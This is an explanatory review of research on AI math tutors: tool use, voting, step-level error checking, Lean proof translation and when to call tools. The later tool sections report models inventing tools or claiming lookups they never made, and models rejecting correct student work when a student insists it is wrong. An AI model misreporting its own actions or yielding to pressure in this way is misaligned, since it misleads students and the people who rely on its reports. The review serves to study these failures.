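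Real interpreters don't corrupt their output, so these figures measure how readily a model accepts a wrong number, not how often a tutor will encounter one. The gap between 2.92 and 3.37 is about 13%, well within the range that models often accept. On word problems, models accepted the altered number less often, in about 21% of cases.

Instructing the models to verify results made them accept wrong numbers less often and largely preserved their accuracy when the output was correct. They also accepted wrong numbers much less often when the same output arrived as background text or from the user instead of as a tool result. Khanmigo adds findings to the tutor's context, so its tutor may be less likely to accept wrong findings. A separate test would be needed to show whether it is also more likely to ignore correct ones.

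### Asking several times instead

A developer can also reduce calculation errors without any tool by having the model solve the problem several times and keeping the most common answer. This technique, called self-consistency, works because random mistakes tend to produce different wrong answers, while correct solutions all reach the same answer.

In their first study, *Learning gain differences between ChatGPT and human tutor generated algebra hints* (2023), Pardos and Bhandari rejected 30% of ChatGPT's hints and proposed self-consistency as a possible remedy. They tried it in a follow-up, *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* (2024), on hints for algebra and statistics problems. The December 2022 version of ChatGPT wrote a full worked solution to each problem. Six undergraduates checked the results, and on average 32% of the hints were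 wrong. To apply self-consistency, Pardos and Bhandari generated ten solutions for each problem, grouped them by final answer and took the largest group, choosing at random if two groups tied.

| Subject | Problems | Wrong with one solution | Wrong after choosing from ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elementary algebra | 24 | 25% | 0% |
| Intermediate algebra | 15 | 47% | 2% |
| College algebra | 11 | 27% | 2% |
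| Statistics | 24 | 29% | 13% |

Algebra improved as much as one could hope for from a calculator, but each subject had few problems, and current models would make far fewer of these errors even without the tool. Statistics improved less, presumably because the model repeated the same mistake on some problems.

Voting among several solutions can lower accuracy when a model repeats the same mistake. Suppose a model gives the same wrong answer every time it is wrong. If it is right 70% of the time, taking the most common answer from ten solutions raises its accuracy to about 90%. If it is right only 40% of the time, the same procedure lowers its accuracy to about 27%. A model that always uses NumPy's default would return 2.92 all ten times, and the unanimous vote would make this wrong answer look certain.

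Code and voting both remove random slips but leave consistent misreadings in place. Voting needs no sandbox or working code, but the model must generate ten solutions for every one it returns. This is less of a burden for hints that a developer prepares in advance than in live conversation. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, so it can't choose among comments on a student's reasoning. A developer can combine the two methods by having the model write several programs independently and flagging the problem for a person when their outputs disagree. No published study seems to compare code with voting in the same tutor.

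Pardos and Bhandari also tested what people learned from the hints. In the follow-up, 274 adults recruited online took a three-question test before and after practicing. Scores rose by 17.0 percentage points with ChatGPT's hints, 11.6 with hints by human tutors and 1.9 with no hints. ChatGPT's hints were significantly better than none, but the difference from the human hints could be due to chance. The first study, with 77 participants, had favored the human hints, though one of its ChatGPT groups already averaged 80% before practicing and had little room to improve. In both studies, a person had removed the wrong hints before anyone saw them. The results show that people can learn from correct generated solutions, but not how much harm the 30% that were wrong would have done.

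### Right answers without the mathematics

A tool can raise the share of correct answers and still make the explanations worse. Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka (2025), in *From Proof to Program*, looked for this effect in seven models with built-in code interpreters. They selected 1,679 competition problems from several collections, choosing those for which Python would be useful but not sufficient. They tested the models on 1,000 of these and kept the rest for training.

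Each model solved the problems with and without code. GPT-5 then assessed the solutions that had reached the right answer. It listed the steps of a reference solution that the model's solution lacked, and it chose which of the two versions was better reasoned, considering logical errors, unjustified assumptions, poor strategy and arithmetic mistakes.

| Model | Correct answers, without → with code | Reference steps missing, without → with code | Reasoning with code preferred |
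|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 30.0% → 28.7% | 45.7% → 49.9% | 41.4% |
| GPT-4.1 | 24.6% → 27.0% | 48.1% → 49.9% | 45.6% |
| o4-mini | 45.1% → 64.4% | 45.5% → 47.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-5 | 67.5% → 71.9% | 38.8% → 43.8% | 44.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 24.3% → 25.1% | 54.2% → 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.4% → 45.7% | 40.2% → 40.9% | 45.4% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 28.0% → 40.5% | 50.9% → 52.8% | 58.6% |
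| Average | 37.8% → 43.3% | 46.2% → 48.8% | 47.6% |

Running code raised accuracy by an average of 5.5 points, but the solutions left out slightly more of the reasoning. Arithmetic errors became less common, while errors of logic, assumption and strategy became more common in nearly all cases. Fatahi Bayat and colleagues call this tool-induced myopia, meaning that the model narrows its reasoning to what the tool can compute.

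The results varied widely between models. Most of the gain in accuracy came from o4-mini and Claude Opus 4. The other five models gained only 1.3 points on average, and one of them, GPT-4.1-mini, lost accuracy. GPT-5 preferred the reasoning with code only for the two models that gained most, and for o4-mini the margin was tiny. Higher accuracy therefore didn't always come with worse reasoning. The only change common to all seven models was a small rise in missing steps. That measure also penalizes valid solutions that take a different route from the reference. In addition, the versions with code may have solved harder problems, where more steps are easy to leave out.

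In one of the paper's examples, the task is to find every set of six consecutive positive integers that can be split into three pairs so that the products of two pairs add up to the product of the third. Gemini 2.5 Flash worked through a few cases by hand and found the set from 6 to 11. It then wrote a script that tried all the pairings up to some limit, which also found 1 to 6 and 2 to 7. The model concluded that this "strongly suggests these are the only solutions". They are the only solutions, but the script can't prove that because it didn't check any sets above the limit.

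The missing argument is short, and it makes the same code part of a proof. If the smallest number is n, the smallest possible sum of two products is n(n + 3) + (n + 1)(n + 2), or 2n² + 6n + 2. The largest possible third product is (n + 4)(n + 5), or n² + 9n + 20. When n is greater than 6, the sum is always larger than the third product, so the script only has to check the six remaining cases.

The difference may not matter to an engineer who needs the three sets, but a student has to solve the next problem without the script, and so needs to learn the inequality. A tutor also needs the steps between question and answer to build hints and find where the student went wrong. If it has only a list of results from a search, it can do little more than tell the student whether the answer is right.

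School problems raise the same difficulty in a milder form. A solver returns x = 7 for 3x − 5 = 16 without showing that the first step is to add 5 to both sides. In the programs that Al-Khalili and colleagues classified, GPT-4 used brute-force search, trying candidate answers one after another, in 20% of its solutions to school word problems, although newer models did this less. On harder competition problems, the GPT models and Qwen relied on search and remembered answers about twice as often as on the school problems.

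Fatahi Bayat and colleagues tested two remedies on GPT-4.1. The simpler one adds a sentence to the prompt telling the model to treat code and its results only as hints and to derive the solution mathematically. GPT-5 rated the resulting reasoning above that of the ordinary version with code in 52.7% of comparisons. But accuracy fell from 27.0% to 25.1%, close to the 24.6% GPT-4.1 scored without code.

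The other remedy is further training. The researchers made pairs of solutions with the same intermediate and final results, in which one solution reasoned through the problem and the other relied on the code. They then trained the model to prefer the first kind. Accuracy rose slightly, to 27.6%, the share of missing steps fell to 46.6%, and GPT-5 chose the new version in 58.2% of comparisons. However, a separate model that scores solutions step by step rated the trained version at 83.3%, below both the ordinary version with code (85.9%) and the one without (88.6%).

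These results come from GPT-4.1 alone, and no one has tested either remedy on students. For a tutor, the prompt is the easier remedy to try first. The loss in accuracy might be smaller on school problems, where the model can usually derive the solution itself. A developer can avoid some of the loss by having the model derive the solution first and run code only to confirm the result.

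## Checking a student's work against a known solution or a proof checker

A solver can give a tutor the answer to 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5, which is 17. If a student answers 9, the tutor also has to find where the work went wrong, which the correct answer alone doesn't show. The tutor needs something to compare the student's lines with, such as algebra software that tests each line, a reference solution that the student doesn't see, or a proof checker.

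### Why judging is harder than solving

A model can solve a problem using whichever working method it handles best, but to check a student's solution it has to follow the student's method and notation, with some steps left out. It also has to find the first error step, the earliest line that is wrong, because later lines may follow correctly from that error.

*The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) lists three ways a step checker can fail. It can accept a wrong solution, reject a correct one, or flag the wrong line. A test that scores only the checker's verdict on whether the solution is correct misses the third failure. In tutoring, that failure leads a student to try to fix a correct line.

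Even a model that is good at solving problems can miss mistakes that it rarely makes itself. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), reasoning errors made up 28% of GPT-5.5's own failures at writing advanced proofs, but 66% of the invalid proofs it accepted when checking. Some of that difference may come from the mix of errors in the proofs it checked.

### Testing each line with algebra software

Suppose the student's work on the equation above has two lines after the problem. Algebra software such as SymPy can solve each line separately.

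| Line | What the student has | All terms on one side | Solution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (the problem) | 3(x − 4) = 2x + 5 | x − 17 = 0 | 17 |
| 2 | 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 | x − 9 = 0 | 9 |
| 3 | x = 9 | x − 9 = 0 | 9 |

The software compares each line with the one before it. The solution changes between lines 1 and 2, so the first error is in line 2. Line 3 follows correctly from line 2, so the tutor shouldn't criticize it. If the software compared every line with the original problem, it would flag both lines 2 and 3.

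This check needs no reference solution, and for school algebra it is exact. It still has gaps:

- **A wrong step can keep the solution.** A student who solves 2x = 4 by subtracting 2 from 4 gets x = 2, which passes.
- **A valid step can change it.** Squaring both sides of √(x + 2) = x gives x + 2 = x², which has the extra solution −1. That is fine as long as the student checks the candidates at the end.
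- **The first line can be wrong.** If a taxi charges $5 plus $3 per mile and the student writes 5x + 3 = 26, every later line may agree with it. Only a comparison with a reference equation exposes the mistake.

The software also needs the student's work as equations. If a language model transcribes the work, it may correct a student's mistaken 3x − 4 to 3x − 12 and hide the error, so it is sensible to show students the transcription.

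A tutor may know that line 2 is wrong without knowing why. The student may believe that the 3 multiplies only the x, may have lost the parentheses while copying, or may know the rule and have slipped. *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) generates different lines of reasoning that end in the same mistake. A tutor can often tell these causes apart by giving the student a second problem. Given 5(x − 2) = 3x, a student with the misconception will probably repeat the mistake and write 5x − 2, while one who slipped probably won't.

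### Verifying first and replying second

Early LLM tutors diagnosed the mistake and wrote the reply in one go. Daheim, Macina and colleagues (2024), in *Stepwise Verification and Remediation of Student Reasoning Errors*, split the job in two. A verifier first examines the student's solution, and a second model reads the verifier's output and writes the reply. They tried three kinds of verification:

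- **Classification.** The verifier outputs only a label, either right or wrong or the number of the first wrong step.
- **Error description.** A language model describes the mistake in its own words, for example "in line 2 the student multiplied only the x by 3".
- **Step alignment.** Software pairs the student's steps with those of a reference solution and lists the steps that match, are missing or are extra.

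The alignment uses the Needleman–Wunsch algorithm, which biologists developed for comparing protein sequences. It fills in a table of scores F(i, j) for the first i reference steps and the first j student steps. Let s be the cosine similarity between the embeddings of reference step i and student step j, t a threshold for a match, and c a small negative score for leaving a step unpaired. If s is at least t, then

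F(i, j) = F(i − 1, j − 1) + s

Otherwise, F(i, j) is the largest of three values: F(i − 1, j − 1) + s − 1 for a near match, F(i − 1, j) + c for a step the student left out, and F(i, j − 1) + c for a step the student added. Tracing the best scores back through the table gives the pairing. With the best settings, this method agreed with human pairings 61% of the time, compared with 44% when the similarities were random. Embeddings capture what a step is about better than its exact numbers, so 3x − 4 = 2x + 5 could easily count as a match for 3x − 12 = 2x + 5.

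To test the verifiers, Daheim and colleagues collected 1,002 wrong attempts at grade-school word problems and had teachers mark the first error in each. GPT-3.5 wrote the attempts, so they may differ from real children's work. The team added correct solutions to balance the test.

With a model-generated reference solution, GPT-3.5's F1 score for judging whether a student's work was correct rose from 0.59 to 0.97. Its score for identifying which step was wrong rose only from 0.42 to 0.61, and the best model reached 0.70 on that task.

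Four teachers then rated replies to 40 conversations without knowing who or what had written them.

| Who wrote the reply | Points to the root cause | Correct | Gives a next step without the full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 alone | 30.0% | 37.5% | 30.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with a broad error category | 27.5% | 22.5% | 37.5% |
| GPT-3.5 with an error description | 57.5% | 62.5% | 45.0% |
| GPT-3.5 with step alignment | 57.5% | 60.0% | 27.5% |
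| Human teacher | 35.0% | 45.0% | 42.5% |

A specific diagnosis helped a great deal, but a category such as "careless" or "misinterpret" didn't. The percentages are shaky because the raters agreed only slightly more than chance would produce, with kappas of 0.13 to 0.25, and judged fewer than half of the human teacher's replies correct. The ranking is more believable than any single percentage.

A wrong description of the student's error can also make the tutor's reply worse. Llama3-70B's replies were correct 71% of the time when the description was right and 33% of the time when it was wrong. GPT-3.5's replies were correct equally often in both cases.

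Telling a small AI tutor whether the student is right may help it more than giving it a worked solution. Petukhova and colleagues trained tutors with and without each kind of information. After the first stage of training, the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gave factually correct replies 46% of the time with neither, 50% with the solution, 56% with a flag for whether the student was right, and 60% with both. A model half that size did as well with the flag alone as with both. After a second stage of training, however, the flag lowered the larger model's score. The flag is still worth trying because algebra software can often produce it without anyone writing out a solution.

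### Locating the first wrong step

Later research focused on locating errors, the task where the reference solution had helped least. In *LLMs cannot spot math errors*, Srivatsa, Maurya and Kochmar told six models that a solution was wrong and asked for the first wrong step. They used the 1,002 attempts from Daheim and colleagues and 2,077 solutions from PRM800K, which has harder problems and about 13 steps per solution, compared with 6 in the first set.

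Each model was tested under three conditions. In the first, it was given only the problem and the student's attempt. The second added the reference solution. The third instead added a corrected version of the student's work, which the model wrote itself using the reference solution and changing as little as possible. For the equation above, the corrected version would be the student's three lines with 3x − 12 in place of 3x − 4, which puts the error beside its correction.

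| Model | Grade-school attempts: alone / reference / corrected work | PRM800K: alone / reference / corrected work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 54.5% / 63.6% / 64.6% | 39.3% / 43.7% / 49.4% |
| LearnLM-1.5-Pro | 54.9% / 64.1% / 63.7% | 42.5% / 49.7% / 51.1% |
| Llama3-70B | 42.5% / 49.5% / 61.3% | 19.6% / 24.1% / 33.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Math | 45.0% / 30.4% / 19.1% | 21.9% / 28.5% / 21.5% |
| Random guess | 18.3% | 9.5% |

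The reference solution improved GPT-4o's result by nine points on the easier attempts. The corrected version added one more point, or about ten attempts, which could be chance. The correction helped more on the longer solutions and for Llama3-70B. One likely reason is that reference solutions often don't match a student's steps. In one example from the paper, the student took six steps and introduced an unknown x, while the reference took three steps and used no unknown. The best predictor of whether a model found the error was how closely the comparison solution matched the student's work.

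Qwen2.5-72B-Math, a model trained to solve problems, got worse on the easier attempts each time it received more help. In its "corrected" versions, it often left the first error in place and added contradictory steps later to reach the right final answer. It could solve the same step correctly when given the problem alone. A developer who uses this method should check the corrected version line by line before the tutor uses it.

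Across the models, the ability to solve a problem was only weakly correlated with the ability to locate the error in a student's solution, at less than 0.2. When students had misread the question, the models tended to point to a line well after the real error, presumably because the arithmetic up to that line looked fine. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) builds a checking method on the distinction between the step where an error begins and the step where it becomes visible.

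### What models can do in 2026

Newer models are much better at checking solutions. In *Language Models Steer on Injected Uncertainty Tokens, but Fail to Self-Monitor*, Theron (2026) tested Claude Opus 5.5 as a grader on 200 solutions from ProcessBench, a benchmark in which people have marked the first wrong step. Given the reference solution, Opus 5.5 named the exact step in 85 of 100 wrong solutions and came within one step in 94. It accepted 97 of 100 correct solutions.

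GPT-4o's 64% was measured on different solutions, which may explain part of the gap. Theron also didn't test Opus 5.5 without the reference solution, so it is unclear how much a current model needs one.

A tutor that has to write its own reference solution can't rely on the model to flag its own errors. Theron asked four open models with 7 to 15 billion parameters to state their confidence after every step. Their stated confidence still averaged 95% or more at the step where they made their first error.

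Other results from 2026 show a trade-off between catching errors and accepting correct work. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* reports results for four models that checked whole grade-school solutions from ProcessBench. One located 46% of the errors and accepted 98% of the correct solutions, while another located 81% of the errors but accepted only 79% of the correct solutions. Most teachers would probably prefer the first model. If students submitted 1,000 solutions and 800 were correct, the second would locate about 70 more errors than the first but reject about 150 more correct solutions.

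A second check can remove some false alarms. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes a system called OSVerify, in which one agent proposes possible errors and another labels each as not real, minor or substantial. The design relies on errors being easier to confirm than to find. In a tutor, algebra software could check suspected algebraic errors.

Models can also locate errors without a reference solution if the work is neatly laid out. In *TrussTutor-Bench*, Apostolakis, Jahedazad and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on statics problems about trusses, the frameworks of bars used in bridges and roofs. They generated student solutions with one planted error and asked each model whether the work was correct. The models found the error and named the right step in 90% to 100% of cases. However, every solution was typeset with numbered steps and clean diagrams, and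 the error was nearly always in step 1 or 2, so a model could partly guess its position. Apostolakis and colleagues call these scores an upper bound.

The same models differed much more when the work was correct and the student insisted that it wasn't, saying that friends, the professor and the textbook's answer key all had a different result. On problems they had solved themselves, the models rejected the correct work in between 1.6% (Gemini 4 Argon) and 50% (GLM-5.3-Flash) of cases. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 95.5% of the problems but confirmed only 78% of the correct solutions. The study had no neutral version of the question, so some of these rejections may be ordinary misjudgments.

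A reference solution might help here, because the tutor could see that the student's work doesn't conflict with it. Apostolakis and colleagues didn't test this.

### Correct answers that look different from the key

A model may fail to recognize that a student's answer matches the correct one, even when the correct answer is in its prompt. This happened in *Can we trust LLMs as a tutor for our students?*, the Munich statistics exam study, in which 70 students worked through up to 38 tasks each. GPT-4 had the correct answers, but about 7% of its comments were faulty, and most of the faulty comments were on students' wrong answers.

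In one task, students had to interpret a regression coefficient of 0.3021. Ten students correctly wrote that each additional euro of household income is associated with 0.3021 euros more spent on vacations. GPT-4 marked this wrong and gave the correct figure as 30 cents, the wording used in the instructors' solution.

The most common error involved the exam's layout. One exercise introduced a new table that the next question depended on, but GPT-4 still used the table from the start of the exercise set. It gave 34 students, almost half the group, wrong values for the quartiles.

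Two tasks accounted for more than a third of these faulty comments, and 13 tasks had none. A developer could find most of the error-prone tasks by running a dozen sample answers to each task through the tutor before students use it. Rewording the task or its reference solution may then be enough to prevent the errors.

Circuit analysis, a first course for electrical engineers, has the same difficulty on a larger scale because its answers include units, rounding and trigonometric functions. In *Enhancing Large Language Models for Automated Homework Assessment in Undergraduate Circuit Analysis*, Chen, Xie and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o compare students' homework with reference solutions and collected its mistakes. Several of these appear below with the euro example from Munich.

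| Student's answer | Reference | Check that settles it |
|---|---|---|
| 26.4 cents | $0.264 | Convert to one unit |
| 0.3021 euros | 30 cents | Convert, then allow for rounding |
| −16/6 | −8/3 | Subtract exactly |
| √74 | 8.602 | Compare decimals within a tolerance |
| −3 sin(2t + 30°) | 3 cos(2t + 120°) | Simplify the difference, or try several values of t |

Software can make all of these checks. Trying several values is useful when the software can't simplify an expression. If two formulas differ at any value by more than rounding error, they aren't equal, and if they agree at ten random values, they almost certainly are.

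Chen, Xie and colleagues improved the prompt instead, in three ways:

1. They replaced one long request with separate ones for the final answer and arithmetic, completeness, method, and units, followed by a summary.
2. They added a short description of the circuit, since GPT-4o couldn't read the diagrams reliably, and named the intended method.
3. They added hints aimed at the mistakes they had seen, such as "Rounding errors in the calculation process should not be treated as calculation errors."

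With the new prompt, GPT-4o assessed 85 of 87 student solutions (97.7%) correctly in every respect, up from 65 (74.7%). A new course would probably see a smaller gain, because the solutions came from the same collection as the mistakes, some hints quote those mistakes word for word, and all 87 solutions were on introductory topics. The team also made the three changes together, so their separate effects are unknown. The hints didn't always work, and GPT-4o still told the student who had −16/6 to double-check the division.

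One of the hints given to GPT-4o is to assume that a different method is valid if the student's final answer is correct. This avoids penalizing students who find their own method, but it also means accepting a wrong method that happens to give the right answer.

*WIP* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, 2025), a report on work in progress, describes a tutor of this kind used in a course of 53 students in spring 2025. GPT-4o had the reference solutions in its prompt and was told not to reveal them. Students typed in their solutions and saw a summary of the four checks, with details on request. In the first week, 91% of 66 responses rated the feedback helpful. One response reported errors, and another came from a student whose answer was marked wrong even though it matched the one the tutor showed as correct. These ratings are weak evidence of accuracy, since a student who could spot a faulty assessment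 would often not have needed it.

### Translating a proof so that software can check it

A proof has no final number to compare, and two correct proofs of the same theorem may share hardly a line. A theorem prover such as Lean can check any valid route, but only if the proof is in its own formal language, which students find hard to learn. *LeanTutor* describes a prototype that hides the formal language from the student and works in three stages:

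1. **Translate and check.** A language model translates the student's proof into Lean one step at a time, and Lean checks each step as it arrives. If Lean reports only that there is more left to prove, the system accepts the step. Any other error message marks the step as wrong, and the translation stops there.
2. **Find a next step.** The model proposes 12 possible next steps in Lean. The system discards those that Lean rejects or that lead in a circle, and searches on from the rest until it has a complete proof.
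3. **Write the feedback.** The model turns Lean's error message and the next step into a description of the mistake, a hint, and an explicit next step.

A student proving by induction that a + b = b + a might correctly reduce one side to S(a + d) and the other to S(d + a), where S(n) is the number after n. If the student then declares the two equal without applying the induction hypothesis, a + d = d + a, the proof is missing a step. A language model might accept this proof because the conclusion is true, but the proof checker Lean rejects it because the two expressions aren't yet the same.

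The developers tested the translation stage on 296 short proofs about addition, multiplication and similar topics, and used another 75 as reference proofs. They wrote the proofs themselves and produced the 146 incorrect ones by deleting a step. They used GPT-4o-mini, a small model even at the time, for the translations.

| | Without a reference proof | With a reference proof |
|---|---|---|
| Single steps translated correctly | 32.9% | 56.8% |
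| Whole correct proofs translated correctly | 6.7% | 18.0% |
| Incorrect proofs translated correctly up to the error, which Lean then caught | 14.4% | 30.1% |

Whole proofs did so much worse because the translator has to get every step right, and the correct proofs had six steps on average. To get 90% of six-step proofs right, a translator would need to be right on about 98% of steps.

The reference proof helped most when the student's proof resembled it. When the step a student needed wasn't in the reference, the model translated it correctly only 32% of the time. In about half of its failures, the model copied a step from the reference instead of translating what the student had written. This weakens the main advantage of a proof checker, which is that it can accept a proof nobody prepared in advance.

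A bad translation can also cause a student's correct step to be marked wrong, because the prototype assumes that any line Lean rejects is the student's mistake. The developers say that spot checks didn't show this to be a big problem, but they give no rate. A safer tutor would translate a rejected step again and, if the attempts gave different results, ask the student to explain the step.

Two graduate students with teaching experience rated the feedback on 21 incorrect proofs from 1 to 5, without knowing which system had produced it. They rated the prototype's hints as more accurate than those from the same model without Lean (3.7 against 3.1), and its explicit next steps as well (3.7 against 2.8). Both scored 3.4 for identifying the student's error. All 21 were proofs that the prototype had translated successfully, which it managed for fewer than a third of the incorrect proofs, so the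 ratings only show how well it does when translation succeeds.

Current models translate mathematics into Lean far better than GPT-4o-mini did, so the prototype's translation rates would almost certainly be much higher today. It would still need a reference proof already written in Lean, and it would still assume that each sentence of the student's proof corresponds to a single formal step, which is rarely true beyond simple exercises. *FaithSieve* (2026) applies the same idea to proofs written by language models and examines whether formal checks can provide evidence of which step went wrong first. It separately scores the verdict on the whole proof and the exact location of the error, and developers of proof tutors should do the same.

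## Deciding when to call a tool and what to pass on to the student

On easy material, a tutor can give worse answers if it searches the course notes, solves the problem and checks each of the student's lines on every message than if it uses no tools. Each call gives the model more text to handle and makes the student wait longer. If a tool works out the whole problem, the tutor is also more likely to give the solution away.

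### When a calculator makes answers worse

*Are Tools All We Need?* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) tested three models on 500 school word problems, each in its original form and in four versions with distracting or reworded sentences added. For example, a problem about how many clips Natalia sold in April and May might gain a sentence about Marcus, who sold clips to other people last summer. GPT-4.1-mini was right 90.7% of the time when it reasoned without tools and 76.6% of the time when it had a calculator.

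The gap was slightly wider on the original problems (93.2% without the calculator and 75.4% with it), so the added sentences don't explain it. The researchers tested two versions in between to find the cause.

| What GPT-4.1-mini had | Accuracy | Change in points |
|---|---|---|
| No tool, ordinary prompt | 90.7% | |
| No tool, prompt in the tool-calling format | 86.8% | −4.0 |
| A calculator that returned nothing useful | 48.8% | −37.9 |
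| A working calculator | 76.6% | +27.8 |

Zhang and colleagues attribute the 37.9-point loss to the calling procedure and the 27.8-point gain to the computing. Both figures are probably too large, because relying on a broken calculator handicaps the model and a working one removes that handicap. The net effect is more reliable. Changing the prompt format lowered the score by 4.0 points, and calling a working calculator lowered it by another 10.2.

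The published counts imply that the calculator corrected about 55 of the 2,500 answers and turned about 408 correct answers into wrong ones. In half of the wrong answers, the model stopped before making all the calculations the problem needed. In another 93 wrong answers, the calculator's last result was correct but the model gave a different answer. Even when the researchers made the calculator return the correct answer to the whole problem, accuracy reached only 82.2%.

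A developer can use the same counts to decide whether a tool is worth calling on every question. Let w be the share of questions the model gets wrong without the tool, f the share of those that the tool fixes, and s the share of right answers that it spoils. Calling the tool every time helps when

wf > (1 − w)s

GPT-4.1-mini got 9% of the problems wrong by itself. Giving it a calculator corrected 24% of those errors but introduced errors in 18% of the problems it had got right. At those rates, the calculator would reduce the total number of errors only if the model got more than 43% of the problems wrong by itself.

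The loss was much smaller when the model used tools to look things up, since one misread passage does less damage than one wrong step in a chain of arithmetic. On questions that combine facts from several passages, GPT-4.1-mini scored 87.1% without tools and 86.4% with tools for searching and reading the text.

Zhang and colleagues tried to recover the accuracy that models lost when given a calculator. They added a gate, a small classifier that, when the model is about to submit an answer, either accepts it or makes the model take at least one more calculator step. They trained the gate mainly on problems that the model had solved without the calculator but not with it. On new problems, the gate raised the accuracy of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, from 50.6% to 69.1%. Accuracy reached 74.9% when the model also had to reflect in words after each calculation, which recovered three quarters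 of the loss. The larger Qwen3-32B recovered 23% of its loss and GPT-4.1-mini only 5%, less than one percentage point. All three models still did better on these problems with no calculator at all.

These three models are small or old, and newer ones can gain a great deal from tools on harder problems. *MathConstraint* (2026) reports that access to Python raised GPT-5.5's accuracy on difficult combinatorial problems from 66.9% to 80.9%, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's from 18.5% to 70.5%. In *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), twelve models solved 17–42% of problems more than 20 steps deep by reasoning alone and 76–94% with an exact solver. The solver made no mistakes, and the remaining failures came from errors the models made in formatting the request, reading the result or copying it.

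The format of the call also affects accuracy. Models usually request a tool by filling in a structured form with its name and inputs, but some can instead write a short program that calls it. *The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (2026) compares the two formats on 309 test cases. Writing programs raised accuracy by 4 to 11 points for three GPT-5.6 models but lowered it by 20 to 27 points for GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4-mini. A developer who changes the tutor's model should therefore test the calling format again.

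### Calls to tools that are missing or unsuitable

If a student asks when an assignment is due and the tutor's only tool is a calculator, the tutor should say that it can't look this up. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2025) tested whether models do so. They wrote requests that each required a specific tool from a set of 296, then withheld that tool. In one test the model had no tools, and in the other it had a single irrelevant one. A response failed if the model invented a tool, used the wrong one, or gave an answer as though it had looked it up.

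| Model | No tool: ordinary → reasoning version | Irrelevant tool: ordinary → reasoning version |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2 | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| DeepSeek-671B | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |

Every model failed more often in its reasoning version. An experiment with Qwen2.5-7B suggests that the reasoning is largely responsible. Training the model to call tools directly raised its failure rate when no tool was available from 34.8% to 41.4%. Training it with the same data and rewards, but requiring it to reason before each call, raised the rate to 90.2%.

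The model failed more often when it had an irrelevant tool than when it had no tools, which is a reason to offer it only tools that suit the current exercise. A tutor's failure rates would probably be lower than those in the tests. In the test without tools, the request named the missing tool, and in the test with an irrelevant tool, the prompt told the model to make function calls "if needed", which may have encouraged it to make one.

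An instruction not to use tools that weren't provided barely helped, lowering the 90.2% failure rate to 87.5%. Further training on examples of honest refusals lowered it to 55.8%, but the model's score on ordinary tool tasks fell from 0.45 to 0.34. When the model requests a nonexistent tool, the application can reject the request, which works better than an instruction. A false claim such as "I checked the syllabus, and it's due on Friday" is harder to catch, because the model may write it without requesting any tool. The application has to compare the reply with its log of the calls that ran.

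### Who decides whether to call

In most systems, the model decides when to call a tool, and it often gets this wrong. *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) compares when models called a tool with when they needed one, judged by what each model could answer unaided. The two differed in 26.5–54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8–41.8% of factual questions. These mismatches included both unnecessary calls and failures to call a needed tool.

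In *To Call or Not to Call*, Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured how much models' scores would improve if they made better decisions about when to search. They had models describe people and things that users had asked chatbots about, first without web search, then with a compulsory search, and finally with a free choice. GPT-5.5 scored 0.85, 0.86 and 0.85 out of 1. Choosing the better of its no-search and compulsory-search answers to each question would have given 0.94, with searches on only 39% of questions. Some of that gain is luck, because GPT-5.5's answers vary between runs and the better of two will tend to score higher even if search has no effect. Still, searching can make answers worse. It lowered the scores of 48 of the 150 good answers that the open model GPT-OSS-120B had given without it.

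Telling a model to call tools less often cuts necessary calls along with unnecessary ones. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) built easy, medium and hard tasks to test three reasons for needing a tool: the numbers are too large, the model doesn't know the fact, or the procedure has too many steps to follow reliably. By default, the models called tools constantly, even on easy tasks, and telling them to use tools "only if necessary" changed this very little. Telling them that tools were expensive reduced calls at every level of difficulty, but for one Qwen model, each call avoided on a hard task lowered accuracy about 2.5 times as much as one avoided on an easy task.

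Asking a model to first consider whether it needs a tool can reduce its accuracy. Llama-3.3-70B's accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9% because it described the tool calls it was going to make but didn't make them.

Sun and colleagues found a more precise signal in the model's internal state. A simple classifier that read this state before the model began to write could predict quite accurately whether the model would fail without a tool. Using this prediction to steer the reply cut tool calls by 38% but lowered accuracy by 1.7%. The method needs access to the model's internals, so it works for an open model on the developer's own hardware but not for a commercial model used through an ordinary API.

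Unlike a general chatbot, a tutoring application already has data on which course and exercise the student is working on, so it can often use fixed rules to decide when to call a tool instead of leaving that decision to the model. Khan Academy compared the two approaches on live traffic.

### What the wait costs

Khanmigo's Math Agent checks the mathematics before the tutor replies. It originally ran on every message in every practice exercise, even in history courses, and students and teachers told Khan Academy that replies took too long. Udeshi and colleagues report three experiments that changed the agent, most of them designed to shorten the wait. Khan Academy randomly assigned conversations to the versions, and the margins below give 95% confidence intervals.

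| Change to the Math Agent | Waiting time | Turns per conversation | Other significant changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep its output under 50 words | Full reply 32.7% ± 1.0% faster | +4.7% ± 3.0% | None reported |
| Skip it when a small model finds no mathematics | Full reply 6.9% ± 0.8% faster | +2.7% ± 2.0% | None reported |
| Skip it outside math courses | Full reply 6.1% ± 0.8% faster | +2.6% ± 2.0% | None reported |
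| Analyze only the student's own steps | First words 7.9% ± 0.6% faster | +7.7% ± 2.3% | Answer giveaways −85.5% ± 5.6%; cognitive engagement −18.1% ± 7.5% |

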